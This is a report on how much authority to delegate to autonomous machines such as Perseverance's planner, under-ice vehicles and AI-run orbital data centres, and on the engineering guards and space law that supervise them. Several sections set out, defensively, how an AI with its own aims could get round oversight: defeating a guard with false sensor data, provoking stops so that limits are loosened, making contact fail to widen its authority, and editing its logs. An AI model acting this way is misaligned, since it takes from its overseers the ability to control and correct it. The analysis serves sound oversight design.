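A guard that checks once a second makes 31.5 million checks a year. With one false alarm in ten million checks, it would stop the machine about three times a year. If each stop lasted four days, that would use up all of Kepler's yearly allowance. Requiring two bad readings in a row would remove most random false alarms, but it would not help with a sensor stuck at a wrong value. It would also delay the guard's response by one second, so the telescope turning at half a degree per second would need another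 half a degree of margin.

The guard also has to measure whatever it limits. A sensor can measure speed, angle, temperature and power, but not whether a goal is harmful. A telescope can point well away from the Sun while photographing something its owners have agreed not to photograph. A model in an orbital data centre could pass one customer's files to another without exceeding any limit on power or bandwidth.

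People can add limits that target the harm more directly, such as a list of addresses to which the model may send each customer's data. They also need to limit totals. If a guard allows engine burns of up to one metre per second, an AI could change the satellite's speed by ten metres per second with ten permitted burns, so the guard should also cap the total over a day or a month. But an AI with a harmful goal can look for actions the limits don't cover, and a guard can't detect a plan made entirely of permitted steps.

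Such an AI might also try to alter the guard. To prevent this, the guard needs its own processor and memory that the AI's computer can't write to, and every route from the AI to the engines has to pass through the guard. The guard also needs its own sensors, with separate power and wiring. If the telescope's guard took the Sun's position from the AI's navigation software, the AI could defeat it by reporting a false position.

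The AI could still influence the people who maintain the guard. It could steer close to a limit so often, and cause so many stops, that its supervisors loosened the limit to get their work done. They should find out what caused the stops before they change anything, and send changes only as signed commands that the guard itself verifies. An update can also weaken a guard by accident. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a software upload that left out the patch for a defective countdown timer.

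The rocket rules offer some protection against such mistakes. The FAA's Part 450 requires a team independent of the developers to test safety-critical software, and TRMC's standard forbids undocumented features and requires new checks after every change. By the same principle, an AI should neither write nor approve the software for the onboard guard that restrains it.

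## How much authority to hand over in advance

An onboard guard enforces limits that people choose, and the AI decides everything those limits leave open. Delegated authority is the set of decisions that people agree in advance a machine may make without asking. To define it fully, they must specify which actions the machine may take, within what limits, for how long, and what event ends the permission early.

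| | Perseverance's onboard planner | Under-ice vehicle | Orbital data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Move or drop activities, run heaters, sleep and wake | Choose its route and depth | Schedule customers' jobs |
| Limits | The times and conditions that people set for each activity | 40 km from the ice edge, 20 m from the ice above | No deletions, no changes to monitoring software |
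| Duration | One plan, usually one to three sols | One 24-hour dive | 24 hours from the last signed permission |
| Event that ends it early | Safe mode | A leak, or only just enough power to return | A failed attestation |

The planner's column describes the real rover, and the other two are illustrations. The duration of a permission matters most when contact fails, because a machine that may act "until further notice" keeps its permission for as long as the blackout lasts. Supervisors can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the radio link. In January 2025 a wildfire near JPL stopped Perseverance's operations for twelve days, according to Maimone and colleagues. The machine also needs some authority after its permission ends. For example, an under-ice vehicle that may no longer explore must still be able to return home.

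*Space Segment Operability* (2008), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, defines four levels of autonomy in how spacecraft carry out their work.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | Example with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follows commands from the ground, with a few onboard functions for safety | Takes a picture when an operator sends the command |
| E2 | Carries out a timetable written on the ground | Takes a picture at 14:10 |
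| E3 | Adapts to events, using procedures written on the ground | Takes a picture when it detects a dust devil |
| E4 | Works towards goals and replans as needed | Fits in as many pictures as the battery allows |

Perseverance's scheduling went from roughly E2 to near E4 when the planner took over. But the levels describe how a spacecraft chooses its actions, not what is at stake. An E2 timetable can include an engine burn that would destroy the craft if done wrong, while an E4 planner may only be able to reorder photographs.

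### Less freedom in a blackout, or more?

There are two opposite rules for what should happen when contact gets worse. One gives the machine less freedom, because its errors will go unseen. Suppose a machine makes *r* mistakes an hour, at random, and each does one unit of damage per hour until people notice it. In a gap of *T* hours without contact it makes *r × T* mistakes on average, and each goes unnoticed for an average of *T ÷ 2* hours, so the expected damage is

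*r × T² ÷ 2*

If a machine makes one mistake every 100 hours, a single 24-hour gap in contact causes 2.88 units of harm on average, while six four-hour gaps cause 0.48 units in total. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but shorter gaps let people correct each one sooner. Curiosity's team limits the rover's work on restricted sols, following the rule that longer gaps call for less authority.

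The other rule gives the machine more freedom, because nobody else can act. If a heater sticks on during the two weeks when the Sun blocks commands to Mars, a rover that needs permission to switch it off will drain its battery while it waits. A ban on acting is also a human decision, made before the heater stuck. The off-switch calculation showed that waiting for supervisors becomes less useful as their information gets older.

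The same formula applies to hazards that only the machine could deal with, since they also do more damage the longer they go unaddressed. How much authority to hand over therefore depends on both the length of the blackout and whether the machine's own mistakes or outside hazards are the bigger danger, which differs from one action to another. During a 48-hour blackout, an orbital data centre might have more freedom than usual to shed heat or shut down a failing processor, and less to delete data, update its own software or take on new customers.

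An AI with aims of its own would have a reason to make contact fail, because the second rule expands its authority whenever that happens. The extra powers should therefore be useful only for protecting the machine, and separate hardware should verify whether a blackout is real.

### Testing the planner

Before Perseverance had its onboard planner, operators gave each activity a fixed start time and a generous duration. When an activity finished early, the rover sat idle but awake, using power. JPL started developing the planner in 2016 and testing it in October 2021, eight months after the rover landed.

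The testers could not try every way a sol (a Martian day) might unfold. The planner reschedules about 16 times a sol, and even if each cycle had only two possible outcomes, there would be 65,536 combinations. Reich and Chien contrast Perseverance with EO-1, an Earth-observing satellite that used an onboard planner for more than 12 years. EO-1's testers had mostly run whole scenarios, first with expected values and then with varied ones. Perseverance is more complicated, and conditions vary more on Mars than in orbit, so its testers mainly checked one capability at a time, such as heating, waking up, or handing over from one plan to the next. They ran most of the formal tests in a software simulation at up to eight times real speed. They used a full-scale copy of the rover on Earth to carry out real activities like driving.

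The campaign had 182 test cases and led to 59 problem reports. The team converted the plans and measurements from about 500 sols of real work on Mars into plans for the new software, and dropped a formal series of randomised tests because the real data was better. Reich and Chien add that randomised tests would have been critical if the planner had been in charge from landing. This seems right, though the real data covered only conditions the rover had already met.

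Operators also had to approve each plan without knowing exactly what the rover would do with it. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original idea was to simulate all the ways a plan might unfold and guard against the bad ones. In practice, operators simulate the most likely course and deal with real problems as they arise. This is workable because each plan is limited. The order of activities may change, but the rover won't drill a rock on a day meant for driving. Simulating only the likely course is reasonable when a surprise usually means a lost observation, but it would be a poor way to approve plans with even one unlikely but irreversible outcome.

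### Three short trials, then routine use

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes the three trials between May and July 2023 in which the planner first controlled the real rover. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. It showed that the planner could start activities early or late, abort one that ran too long, and hand back control. The second added contact windows, heating and sleep. In the third, the planner ran the rover for a whole Martian day, with real engineering and science activities.

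In August the operators rehearsed for two weeks with the full-scale copy, and over 150 people received training. Routine use began on 5 October 2023. At first the planner could stretch, shrink and shift activities but had to keep them in order. Later the team let it change the order, lengthen drives and add optional activities if there was energy to spare. By May 2024 the operators were using all the functions they wanted. They never switched on several others, because the benefit didn't justify the testing and other work.

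The team had also practised returning to fixed schedules and written down when it would do so. Most of the criteria concerned the people. For example, the team would reconsider if planning shifts for single sols stayed above eight hours or if operators needed too many workarounds. As for the rover's heating, the team would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly", according to the notes in Hazelrig and colleagues' talk.

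Heating was a reasonable concern. By early 2025 the mission had logged 159 anomalies since October 2023, 25 of them connected with the new way of working. Six of those 25 involved activities that failed or didn't start as expected, and Waldram attributes more than half of the blame for those six to flaws in the heating information the planner used. Operators prepared that information with new scripts and manual checks, so delegation had moved some of the opportunities for human error from writing the timetable to preparing the planner's instructions.

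### Why the operators went back to fixed schedules

Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols by 25 September 2025. In that time the rover carried out 11,864 activities, drove 17.4 kilometres and took eight rock cores. Chien reports "zero returns" to fixed schedules except for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. Chien's later summary, also titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026), gives totals of over 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

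Besides conjunction, Waldram lists a flight software update as an exception, and Hazelrig and colleagues note that planning in safe mode also requires fixed schedules. More importantly, all three accounts agree that no anomaly in the planner forced the team to stop using it. With no such anomaly in 656 sols, the rule of three still allows a rate as high as about one in 220 sols.

None of them explains why conjunction needed a fixed schedule, but there are some likely reasons. The planner saves time and energy for more work, and a rover that can't receive commands for two weeks has little work to do. A plan normally covers one to three sols and uses heating tables that people prepare on Earth, and tables made for the next few sols might not suit the end of the two weeks. Nobody could have corrected a bad schedule, either. Timing probably mattered too, because the only conjunction in those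 two years came in November 2023, about five weeks after routine use began, when the team had little experience with the planner.

This is weak evidence for the rule of allowing less freedom during a blackout, although it seems to fit the rule. It is a single case from an early stage, when the team had little to gain from doing otherwise. On ordinary weekends, by contrast, the team left the planner in charge of three-sol plans.

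Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the planner has significantly reduced the rover's idle time, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10 percent. Part of this gain comes from optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has time and energy left. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of these activities ran, adding about 7.7 percent to the planned work. Chien thinks it is more valuable that the rover often finishes with more charge than people predicted, so it can skip days of recharging and reach its next target sooner.

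Too much caution can also keep a rover from driving itself. When Perseverance landed, it was allowed to drive itself only on slopes of up to 16 degrees, a limit based on the worst results of a test rover in pure sand. Maimone and colleagues report that this was enough for nearly all the driving on the crater floor in the first three years. Then, from 20 March to 24 May 2024, the rover couldn't drive itself at all, because the ground was too steep or too rocky for its settings. The team raised the limit after simulations showed that this wouldn't harm performance.

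The rover received new driving software in August 2025, but it wasn't authorized to use some of the features until engineers had tested them on Earth. They couldn't finish that testing because they had taken motors from the rover's full-scale copy for another test, so the features stayed switched off for months.

### A route that people could still reject

Anthropic's model Claude planned the rover's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. It used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a route in ten-metre segments. It then criticised and revised the route and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. After engineers checked the commands in simulation, the rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, according to JPL.

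The engineers made only minor changes to Claude's route. Anthropic reports that they divided one part of it more finely because ground-level pictures, which Claude had not been shown, gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples bordering a narrow passage. A simulation can only find hazards that are in its terrain data, however many variables it tracks. The human review was useful here because the engineers had evidence that Claude lacked. If they had seen only the same orbital pictures, they might well have approved the original route.

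Claude is far more capable than the onboard planner, but it had less authority. It could only propose routes, and people had hours to reject them. This arrangement is sensible because engineers can work out what the planner will do with a given set of inputs, which they can't do for a large language model. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve their route-planning time, but that wouldn't be worthwhile if it meant spending less time looking at the ground-level pictures.

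### A mission without commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine asteroids, wants to go much further. In 2027 it plans to launch Autonomy-1, a spacecraft meant to complete its mission after separating from the rocket "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). According to a Ukrainian version of the article, Футуро's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах*, the craft will stay in Earth orbit and send down telemetry and scientific data, but will receive nothing from the ground. An AI system called Solo will make the decisions, on top of the company's conventional flight software.

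AstroForge chose to hand over this authority even though a satellite in Earth orbit is easy to command. The company wants to run many probes without paying people to operate each one, and it is using a deliberately simple mission to test whether it can. Engineers will be able to see from the telemetry what Solo did and why, but the company plans for them not to intervene, so they will observe the mission without supervising it.

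Solo will first fly on another AstroForge mission, DeepSpace-2, in what engineers call shadow mode. It will receive the spacecraft's real data and make decisions, but the spacecraft won't carry them out. Shadow mode is a safe and inexpensive way to find obvious mistakes, but it can't show how Solo would cope with the results of its own decisions. Suppose Solo would have turned the craft at noon, but the controllers left it where it was. All the data after noon then comes from a craft in a position that Solo would not have chosen. Perseverance's team tested this with half an hour of real control, then a longer trial, then a sol. AstroForge has announced no such step between shadow mode and a whole mission.

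The company has already lost one spacecraft, Odin, after communication problems in 2025. Losing Autonomy-1 would mostly hurt the company itself, but a collision with another satellite would also hurt that satellite's owner.

### Deciding beforehand how much loss to accept

Teams that send vehicles under ice have long had to accept that some won't return. In *Predicting Risk in Missions under Sea Ice with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2008), Gwyn Griffiths and Mario Brito of Britain's National Oceanography Centre described a way to decide openly whether to risk a vehicle. Its owner states the highest acceptable chance of loss. Engineers then estimate the actual chance, and the mission goes ahead only if their estimate is within that limit.

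The probability of losing a vehicle is hard to estimate because so few have been lost. In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) asked eight experts to assess the 63 faults and incidents in the history of the British vehicle Autosub3. The experts judged how likely each one would have been to cause the loss of the vehicle in a given environment. The environment matters because a motor failure that is a nuisance in open water may cause the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf.

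They combined the answers into a chance of surviving a mission of a given length. For each fault, let *P* be the experts' probability of loss and *n* the number of past missions that got at least as far as the point where the fault appeared. Then

*chance of survival = (1 − P₁ ÷ n₁) × (1 − P₂ ÷ n₂) × …*

with one term for every fault that appeared within the planned distance. Suppose there were ten such faults, each with *P* = 0.3 and *n* = 20. Each term is 0.985, and the chance of survival is 0.86. An owner who accepts a 10 percent chance of loss would have to refuse this mission. If engineers permanently fixed four of the ten faults, the chance of loss would fall to about 9 percent and the mission could go ahead. They could also shorten it, or run the vehicle in open water first, where early faults do little harm.

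In January 2009, Autosub3 made six missions beneath the floating end of Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, covering about 500 kilometres, and returned from all of them. In 2022, the University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres beneath Antarctica's Dotson Ice Shelf. Its team took it back there in January 2024, and it did not return from a dive.

Neither outcome shows whether anyone had estimated the risk correctly. An owner who accepts a 10 percent chance of loss on each campaign is more likely than not to lose a vehicle within seven campaigns. When a vehicle disappears, its records are lost too, so a fault history mostly contains faults that vehicles survived. The experts have to guess at the faults that caused losses, which matter most.

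Despite this weakness, the method suits the loss of one's own vehicle. The owner knows what the vehicle is worth, gets the benefit of the data, and can lose little more than the vehicle and the season's work. Harm to other people is different, because they have neither agreed to the risk nor received anything for it. The owner of an orbital data centre may accept a 1 percent chance per year of losing the satellite, but has no right to accept a 1 percent chance of scattering debris across an orbit that hundreds of others use. The same calculation can also be used for harm to others, as in the American launch rules on expected casualties, but there a regulator, not the company that owns the rocket, chooses the acceptable number.

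The calculation also depends on past faults being a fair guide to future ones, which is doubtful for an AI that might behave differently when nobody is watching. Eight experts can judge what a leaking seal would do under an ice shelf, but they have no comparable history for judging hidden aims. And if an operator puts the same model on 100 satellites, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once, so treating the small risks as independent and multiplying them would give far too low a figure.

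### What to delegate

How much authority to hand over depends on whether people could undo the action, whether it can wait for an answer, who would bear the harm, and how good the evidence will be afterwards. These considerations often conflict.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Can it wait? | Who bears the harm? | Later evidence | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner drops a photograph | Usually, by trying again | No | The mission | Good, through replay | Free choice within the plan |
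| An under-ice vehicle goes 5 km farther in | Not if it gets stuck | No | Mostly the owner | Good if it returns, otherwise none | Free choice within the accepted chance of loss |
| A data centre deletes a customer's files | No | Yes | The customer | Good, if separate software keeps the log | None without approval |
| A data centre dodges another satellite | No | Often not | Other operators too | Good for the path, poor for the reasons | Only manoeuvres approved in advance |

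The best starting point is how long a decision can wait. If it can wait longer than the correction time, asking has little downside, and the machine should ask before doing anything that people can't undo or that could harm others. Delegation is worth considering only when the decision can't wait that long, or when asking every time would use up most of the machine's working life, as it would for a rover that reschedules 16 times a day.

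How long the authority lasts and whether it grows should depend on later evidence. Perseverance's planner got more freedom because each sol left a record that engineers could replay to check whether a schedule was good or had worked by luck. If supervisors will learn little about what a machine did, a year without complaints gives them little reason to expand its freedom. They should grant permission for short periods and let it expire unless somebody renews it.

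The hardest decisions are those that must be made quickly, can't be undone and could endanger other people, such as how to avoid a collision in a crowded orbit. Even if the operator refuses to delegate such a decision, people can't make it in time, because the satellites will meet before anyone can respond. The operator can approve a short list of manoeuvres in advance, tell other operators what the satellite will do, and have the onboard guard block everything else. If no such list would be safe enough, the operator can only put the satellite in a less crowded orbit, where it will seldom have to make these decisions.

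## Who is legally responsible for supervision

Under international law, a government is responsible for what a company's satellite does, even though the company can decide how much authority to give it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Article VI requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for companies' activities. Under Article VIII, the state that registered a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. American law therefore applies to an orbital data centre registered in the United States, whichever country it is passing over.

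Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies as well. Satellites at the time did little beyond what people on the ground told them to do, so the negotiators had no pressing reason to ask what supervision would mean for a spacecraft that made its own decisions.

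The treaty doesn't cover all three of this report's examples in the same way. Perseverance belongs to a government agency, so the United States is directly responsible for it. The under-ice vehicle comes under the law of the sea, which gives most duties to the country whose flag a ship flies. Whether a small uncrewed submersible counts as a ship is unsettled.

### What "continuing supervision" requires

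On one reading of Article VI, a government must supervise each decision a private craft makes. The text gives this reading some support, because "continuing supervision" must add something to "authorization". But such supervision would be hard to carry out. If each of a million satellites made one manoeuvre a week, officials would have to judge about 143,000 manoeuvres a day, or five every three seconds. A government could not supervise a private rover on Mars this way at all.

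On the other reading, a government supervises the operator. It reviews the mission before launch, sets conditions, requires reports and can withdraw its permission. Article VI refers to the activities of "non-governmental entities", a term that covers companies but not satellites. Governments have also generally acted as though this reading were correct. They license operators and don't approve each manoeuvre, and how countries apply a treaty is evidence of its meaning.

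The second reading is more convincing, but it could allow supervision that exists only on paper. A company might send its regulator a flawless annual report without knowing what its model has been doing. The software can also change completely after launch. If a government approves a satellite with one AI model and is never told that the operator has replaced it, the government has authorised the mission but is hardly supervising it. At a minimum, the operator should have to keep evidence of what the machine does, report important changes and be able to end its authority.

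AstroForge's Autonomy-1, a spacecraft meant to complete its mission without a command from the ground, would plainly fail the first test. It could pass the second if the regulator knew about the plan when it approved the mission and somebody had a duty to act on the telemetry. It would still need a working receiver, because the Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, require every space station to have a device that lets people stop its radio transmissions immediately by command. This is the nearest thing in space law to a compulsory off switch, but it stops only the radio transmissions, and the computer can keep running.

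### Who pays for damage

The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the launching state liable for damage caused by a space object. A launching state can be the country that launched the object, arranged the launch, or provided the territory or facility. If several countries qualify, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone made a mistake if the damage is on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million.

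A launching state pays for damage to another country's satellite only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The convention doesn't define fault, and there are few past cases to guide its interpretation. When a working American satellite, Iridium 33, collided with the dead Russian satellite Kosmos 2251 in 2009, neither country made a public claim under the convention.

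If an orbital data centre run by an AI turns into the path of a foreign weather satellite and destroys it, the claimant has to find a human mistake behind the turn, because the AI is not a person. The developers may have tested the model badly, or the operator may have ignored a warning. Radar can show where the data centre went but not why. Any explanation would be in the operator's logs and software, which the convention gives the claimant no right to see. If the AI could edit its own logs, the operator may not have a reliable explanation either.

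If the two governments can't agree within a year, either can ask for a claims commission. The commission's award is a recommendation unless both governments have agreed to be bound by it.

The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 suggests how a commission might deal with the missing evidence. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and Britain couldn't investigate freely there. The International Court of Justice said that a state in this position should have more freedom to rely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The case concerned a state's control of its own territory, but a government has a similar advantage over the claimant if it has jurisdiction over a satellite and its company holds all the records.

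A stricter rule would make the owner of an AI-run satellite pay without proof of fault, as for damage on the ground. This works for ground damage but less well when two AI-run satellites collide, because each owner would have to pay for the other's loss even if only one satellite had left its announced path. It might be better to presume fault when an operator can't produce signed, complete records. Operators would then have a financial reason to protect those records from the AI.

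The convention also leaves out much of the harm an orbital data centre could do. It covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, so it probably doesn't help customers if a model leaks their files. A launching state's own citizens can't use it against their government. Both groups would have to rely on contracts and ordinary national law.

### Rules for a lost link

No space treaty prescribes what a satellite must do when it loses contact. Safe mode and the command-loss timer come from engineering practice. Weapons, ships and drones have more explicit rules.

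| Machine | What should happen when the link fails | Force of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed US platform | It must not select and attack new targets | Pentagon policy, in a 2023 directive |
| Autonomous cargo ship | It goes into a fallback state that its designers have defined | An international code, voluntary at first |
| Delivery drone certified in the US | It immediately follows a preset plan to fly, circle, land or end the flight | A condition of certification |
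| Small drone in several EU classes | It tries to regain the link and, if that fails, ends the flight with less danger to others | A product requirement |

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. If contact fails, the directive allows the weapon to attack those targets but not to choose others.

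The rule doesn't apply to weapons that the Pentagon designs to select targets without an operator. Those weapons generally need approval from senior officials, who can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive requires the weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off or request input from an operator. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

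The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, bases its code for autonomous ships on an operational envelope, the set of conditions in which a ship's autonomous functions are meant to work. A ship that can't stay inside the envelope, for instance because its connection fails, enters the fallback state. The ship must also have a human master, who needn't be aboard but must be able to intervene when necessary. In June 2025 the organisation scheduled the voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory one for adoption in 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. The code is for cargo ships, so it wouldn't cover the under-ice vehicle even if the vehicle counted as a ship.

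Drone rules are the most concrete, partly because a drone can usually land within minutes. Satellites and vehicles under an ice shelf cannot stop so easily. Under one of the American criteria for delivery drones, a drone must not take off if its control link is below a stated minimum quality. This rule would transfer well to orbital data centres, which could have to postpone non-urgent software updates and engine burns when the link is too poor for people to check the result. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, which would replace many case-by-case permissions.

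### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers AI more generally. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, policing and some infrastructure. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

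The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A satellite launched in 2027 for a five-year mission would be subject to the requirement for at least part of that mission under any of these dates.

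The law can apply even if the computer is in orbit. If a European employer uses a model on an American satellite to rank job applicants, the model is high-risk because of its purpose and where people use its output. Oversight is fairly easy in this case because the recruiter can ignore the ranking and the company can cut off ground access to the model, whatever the satellite is doing.

It is less clear whether the AI that flies the satellite is high-risk. It might be if it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The Act's introductory text gives the fire alarm controls of a cloud computing centre as an example of a safety component, but lawyers could argue about whether software that steers a satellite is similar enough. The Act also exempts military systems and AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The research exemption would probably cover the AI in a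 European under-ice vehicle or planetary rover.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for a stop. A stop command that took 20 hours to reach a rover might therefore satisfy the wording if that delay suited the risks, but it would be useless against a hazard that developed within an hour. The article also allows a "similar procedure" to a stop button. For a machine out of reach, regulators would do better to accept an onboard guard or an expiring permission as that procedure, and to ask for proof that it works without the AI's cooperation.

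### What Starmind's licence covers

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio use in the United States, authorised SpaceX to deploy up to a million data centre satellites called Starmind. The order is 14 pages long, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026) gives its main terms.

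| Subject | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Orbits | Six bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometres |
| Command | A backup radio system for emergency telemetry, tracking and command |
| Debris | A plan accepted only for satellites below 600 kilometres, with a new application needed before any go higher |
| Disposal | No decision yet on SpaceX's request to leave some higher satellites in orbit around the Earth or the Sun |
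| Deadlines | One working satellite by 25 November 2033, then 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and a million by 2040 |

Most of Starmind's traffic will travel by laser to other satellites, including those in SpaceX's Starlink network. The backup radio gives the operator a second route for a stop command. This route is independent only if the AI can't control the radio or the computer that carries out the command, and none of the terms Riley reports require that. If a regulator ordered the radio off, the lasers would still work, but the operator would lose one way to stop the satellite.

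Disposal matters for oversight as well as for debris, because it determines whether a satellite's computers survive. Satellites that re-enter the atmosphere burn up, along with their computers. If SpaceX leaves dead satellites in high orbits or around the Sun, people will have to trust that an earlier shutdown worked. Operators already drain the fuel and batteries of retired satellites to prevent explosions. When they retire an orbital data centre, they should also permanently disconnect its solar panels so that nobody can restart the computers.

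None of the terms that Riley reports concern the AI aboard, such as which models may run, what a model may control or how anyone would verify a shutdown. This is unsurprising given the FCC's legal role. *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the FCC's July order that rewrote the satellite rules, describes the commission's licensing as "apparatus-based", which means that it authorises people to operate particular transmitting equipment. Akin Gump's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026) says the new rules focus on spectrum, interference, national security and debris. In the Starmind case, the FCC held that even the satellites' infrared brightness, which worries astronomers, was outside the scope of a radio licence, and a language model's conduct has even less to do with radio.

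The objections Riley reports weren't about AI oversight either. The petitioners were Amazon's satellite business, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. Amazon called the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". The FCC rejected all three petitions and found that its rules don't limit the number of satellites in one constellation.

Amazon may be right about the ambition. In *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX has told investors that its goal for computing in orbit needs thousands of launches a year, while Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. Canales used to work at Viasat, one of the losing petitioners, but that doesn't affect the launch figures. Even a pilot fleet would raise the question of who is legally responsible for supervising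 it, and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has said that the first satellite could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027.

Among the other American regulators, the FAA licenses launches and re-entries, and the Commerce Department licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. No agency has general responsibility for what a private satellite does between launch and re-entry, although Article VI requires the United States to supervise that activity. An operator could meet every condition about radio and debris without any official asking what its AI is allowed to do.

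### Whether governments can still reach an orbital data centre

Critics of orbital data centres can argue that they put AI beyond inspection and shutdown. Police with a warrant can enter a building and switch off the power, but they can't enter a satellite. The Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, provided the visits are reciprocal, but it creates no such right for satellites in orbit. A foreign government that suspects a satellite is running a dangerous model can't order a shutdown either, because Article VIII leaves jurisdiction with the state that registered the satellite.

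The people and equipment a satellite depends on are mostly on the ground, so a government can give orders to the operator's staff, close ground stations, withdraw a licence or refuse launches. Some of these measures take effect much faster than others.

| Measure | What it stops | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| An order to the operator | The model, if both the staff and the satellite obey | Minutes to hours |
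| Closing ground stations | Traffic through that country | Hours to days |
| Withdrawing the licence | The right to transmit | Weeks or longer |
| Refusing launches | Replacement satellites | Years |

The last measure works slowly but is hard to avoid. If satellites last five years, a fleet of a million needs about 550 replacements a day, and without them the fleet would shrink by about a fifth of its original size each year. Moving the company abroad wouldn't entirely free it from these controls. The country that launched a satellite remains a launching state, and a foreign-licensed operator needs the FCC's permission to serve American customers.

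The reply is persuasive when the operator is a company that wants to stay in business. It is much weaker if an AI or an intruder on the satellite ignores the operator's commands, because it will also ignore a court order. Closing one country's ground stations may not isolate the satellite, since lasers can relay its traffic through other satellites to a ground station in another country. Whoever runs the laser network would also have to refuse the satellite's messages.

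In Starmind's case that is SpaceX again. The company builds and launches the satellites, operates the network that connects them, and has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, according to Riley. This makes an order easy to deliver, since one company can act on every part of the system. But an official who asks the satellite's owner, the launch company, the network operator and the model's developer for evidence may get four answers from the same source. A condition that somebody else own some of the ground stations and telemetry records would give officials a second source and impose only a modest burden.

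The critics' stronger argument is still the one about inspection. Governments can probably stop most of what a cooperative operator's satellites do, but they are much less able to find out whether they need to. Legal authority over the company doesn't give them the evidence they lack about the computer.

### Certificates, attestation and incident reports

Inspectors can first gather that evidence before launch, while they can still open the machine. The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce has proposed a voluntary certification for missions that existing rules don't clearly cover, and the FCC says in its July order that it will build such certificates into its own licences as far as it can. The certification could include an official review of what an AI-run satellite may do, which would help fill the gap left by Article VI. But a company whose design might fail the review has little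 reason to volunteer for it, so the review should be compulsory for satellites in which an AI controls the engines or the security of customers' data.

Inspectors should see the stop command work twice, once with the AI running normally and once with the AI's computer disconnected or sending false data. They should also check that the guard and the reporting software are separate from the model. In a large fleet, they would have to inspect a random sample. By the rule of three, if they opened 300 satellites and found nothing wrong, up to about 1 percent of the others could still have an unapproved processor, or about 10,000 satellites in a fleet of a million.

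A certificate also goes out of date. An operator that replaced its model every six months would use 40 models over the default 20-year licence term in the FCC's new rules. A certificate should therefore name the approved software and require new tests before the operator changes anything that controls the satellite or its monitoring. Urgent security repairs would need an exception, with the review afterwards, because delaying them could do more harm.

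Attestation could show whether the operator has kept to the certificate. Regulators would need to decide who may send a challenge, how often, and what happens when a satellite fails one. They should choose the timing of the challenges themselves and let the model's permission to run expire if a valid answer doesn't arrive. A failed check should stop the model but not the flight software. Foreign governments might also accept the results if they could send some of the challenges through their own ground stations.

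The EU AI Act's rules on incident reports are a starting point. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it, or two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI probably played a part. For a distant machine, establishing that may take weeks of replay, and a false log may keep the operator from becoming aware of the incident.

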